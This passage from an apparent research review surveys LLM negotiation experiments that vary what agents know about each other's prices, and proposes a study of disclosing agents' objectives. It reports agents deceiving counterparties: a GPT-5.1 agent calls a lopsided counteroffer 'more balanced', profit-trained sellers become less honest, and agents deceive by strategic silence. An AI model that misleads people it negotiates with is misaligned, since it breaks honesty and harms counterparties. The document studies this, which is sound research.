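### Negotiations that vary what each side knows

None of these experiments compares hidden objectives with disclosed ones. Some negotiation experiments come closer by keeping the models and rules the same and varying whether each side knows the other's reservation price (the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept).

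In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) had pairs of agents bargain over everyday goods such as rice and soap. The rules are the same as in the sealed-offer game described earlier, except that the agents have up to six rounds and send a message with each offer. Some price always suits both sides. The table gives the buyer's share of the available gain for two of the five models. Each figure is an average over 80 negotiations.

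| Who knows both prices | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents | 52% | 50% |
| Only the seller | 70% | 59% |
| Only the buyer | 32% | 33% |
| Neither agent | 53% | 44% |

The agents reached a deal at least 97.5% of the time in every condition, so disclosure could hardly increase agreement. When both agents knew both prices, they split the gain about evenly. When only one knew both, the other did better, the opposite of what theory predicts. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, letting the seller see the buyer's price raised the buyer's share from 53% to 70%. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that the uninformed agent opens with an extreme offer and the informed one concedes towards it.

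In other experiments, agents did worse when the other side received their information. Huang and colleagues gave a supplier varying amounts of information about a buyer. The supplier took the largest share when it could see the buyer's limit, 56% of the gain in one setting and 68% in another, but they ran only three negotiations per condition. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) compared pairs of negotiations with a scripted counterparty, adding a single disclosing sentence to the agent's side in one version. When both versions ended in a deal and the agent hadn't already disclosed the information, the sentence lowered the agent's normalised gain by 0.30 to 0.32. Across all pairs, it also made a deal 11 to 18 percentage points less likely. Because the counterparty's reactions were scripted, this result shows how much disclosure can hurt an agent when the counterparty uses the information,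 but not how often real counterparties would use it.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should Know What?*, tested ten models, including several of the strongest available. They told every agent to maximise its own gain and varied only how much the agents knew about one another's values. In the limited condition, agents exchanging two goods knew which good the other preferred, agents bargaining over a price knew whether any price would suit both, and agents in an auction knew the order of the traders' values. In the full condition, the agents knew the exact values. The table shows some results for games between copies of the same model. The bargaining score is 1 for an even split, and 0 if the agents fail to agree or one takes everything.

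| Game and measure | Model | Limited information | Exact values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange of two goods, share of possible gains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 72% | 86% |
| Exchange of two goods, share of possible gains | GPT-6 Sol | 98% | 91% |
| Bargaining with six messages, score | GPT-6 Sol | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Bargaining with six messages, score | Grok 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Sonnet 5 | 94% | 92% |
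| Auction, share of possible gains | Claude Opus 5.5 | 95% | 64% |

Exact values helped most when a good deal was hard to find. When there were ten goods to exchange instead of two, nine of the ten models achieved higher total gains with exact values. When a good deal was easy to find, exact values could lead agents to demand more. In exchanges where the second agent had more scope to do this, exact values raised the second agent's gain by 11.1 percentage points with GPT-6 Sol but lowered the first agent's gain by 22.5 points.

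In bargaining, disclosing exact values could produce more deals but less even ones. With four messages, disclosure raised GPT-5.1's rate of agreement from 70% to 93%, but the average evenness score of its agreements fell from 0.84 (equivalent to a 70–30 split) to 0.24 (roughly 94–6). With one offer and one reply, a GPT-5.1 seller took 97% of the gain when it moved first, as the theory of take-it-or-leave-it offers predicts, and less than 1% when it moved second. Several other models divided the gain much more evenly when they could exchange six messages.

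In the auction, three buyers and three sellers each submit one price and can't revise it. When exact values were disclosed, sellers asked for more in all ten models and buyers bid less in nine, so many bids no longer reached the asks. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't explain these lost trades, because it concerns private values. Suppose a buyer values a good at 0.9, it costs the seller 0.3, and both know this. Any price in between is an equilibrium if both name it. If the buyer bids 0.4 and the seller asks 0.8, they lose a gain of 0.6 because they didn't settle on the same price, even though both knew a deal was possible.

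A mediator may use the information better than the agents can. In another test by Erdogan and colleagues, a mediator proposed exchanges that would maximise the total gain, and the agents could refuse. When it had the agents' exact values, the results were close to the best possible, while agents negotiating directly in the same markets did better with limited information. It may therefore matter whether an agent discloses its values to its counterparty or to a neutral program.

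### False statements and what agents gain from them

These negotiation experiments provide much less evidence about whether disclosure reduces lying. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had another model rate, from 0 to 4, how honest agents were about their own prices. A rating of 2 means withholding information without lying, and 1 means making misleading claims that are technically true. When only one agent knew both prices, its average rating was between 1.0 and 1.3. The researchers didn't rate negotiations in which both agents knew both prices, so there is no comparison with full disclosure.

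Erdogan and colleagues report misleading claims only as examples. In one, a GPT-5.1 agent described its counteroffer as "more balanced" although the offer raised the agent's share from 27% to 93%. The counterparty objected, and the two reached a more even deal.

In the study by Miceli-Barone and colleagues, the informed agents misled their counterparties but still got the smaller share. The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to maximise its own profit. The trained sellers got higher prices, and their honesty ratings fell by up to 0.72. In one case, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit. But when the researchers trained a single model to play both sides, its messages stayed bland while its offers became more extreme, so it is unclear how much of the extra profit came from dishonesty and how much from harder bargaining.

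The amount of deception researchers find also depends on what they count. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, buyers made deceptive statements about their private type at an average rate of 1.4% or 4.0%, depending on the type, but withheld the information about 47% of the time. A language model assigned these labels and nobody validated them, so the rates are only a rough guide. Shi (2026) found in *The Structure of Deception* that when simulated agents gathered resources and talked freely, planned deception took the form of silence, which researchers would miss if they checked only whether messages were true.

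### How to test disclosure directly

The study by Erdogan and colleagues comes closest to isolating disclosure, but every agent in it wanted the same kind of thing, namely its own gain. Learning how much a profit-seeking counterparty would pay is different from learning that it wants one's project to fail. An experiment that tested disclosure of the objective itself could work like this:

1. Give each agent an objective at random, such as maximising its own payoff or never exploiting a cooperator.
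2. Have pairs of agents play a game in which they also have private facts and make plans, such as the joint order with a private quote from a rival supplier.
3. In half the games, show each agent the other's true objective, and tell both agents that they can each see it. Keep everything else the same.
4. Count false statements about objectives, facts and plans separately, along with cases where an agent withholds something that would have changed the other's choice.
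5. For each false statement, replay the game from that point with a true statement in its place, and compare the deceiver's payoffs.

The last step would measure the incentive to deceive. Researchers would have to repeat the replays because the same model can respond differently to the same message. They would also need more games than the Werewolf study, which used 30 per setting. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 13.75 points from that study's baseline, they would need about 190 games per setting.

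Some of the objectives should come from training rather than instructions. A model instructed to sabotage its team may treat this as a role to play, and its earlier training may conflict with the instruction. Models trained to have hidden behaviours for auditing games would be a useful alternative, because the researchers know what they instilled and can describe it accurately to the counterparty. A further condition could sometimes display a false objective, to test how much unreliable disclosure changes the results.

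If the theory is right, accurate disclosure of objectives should remove the gain from lying about them but leave much of the gain from lying about facts and plans. Agents might then lie more about facts and plans, so the total number of false statements could stay the same even if disclosure worked as intended.
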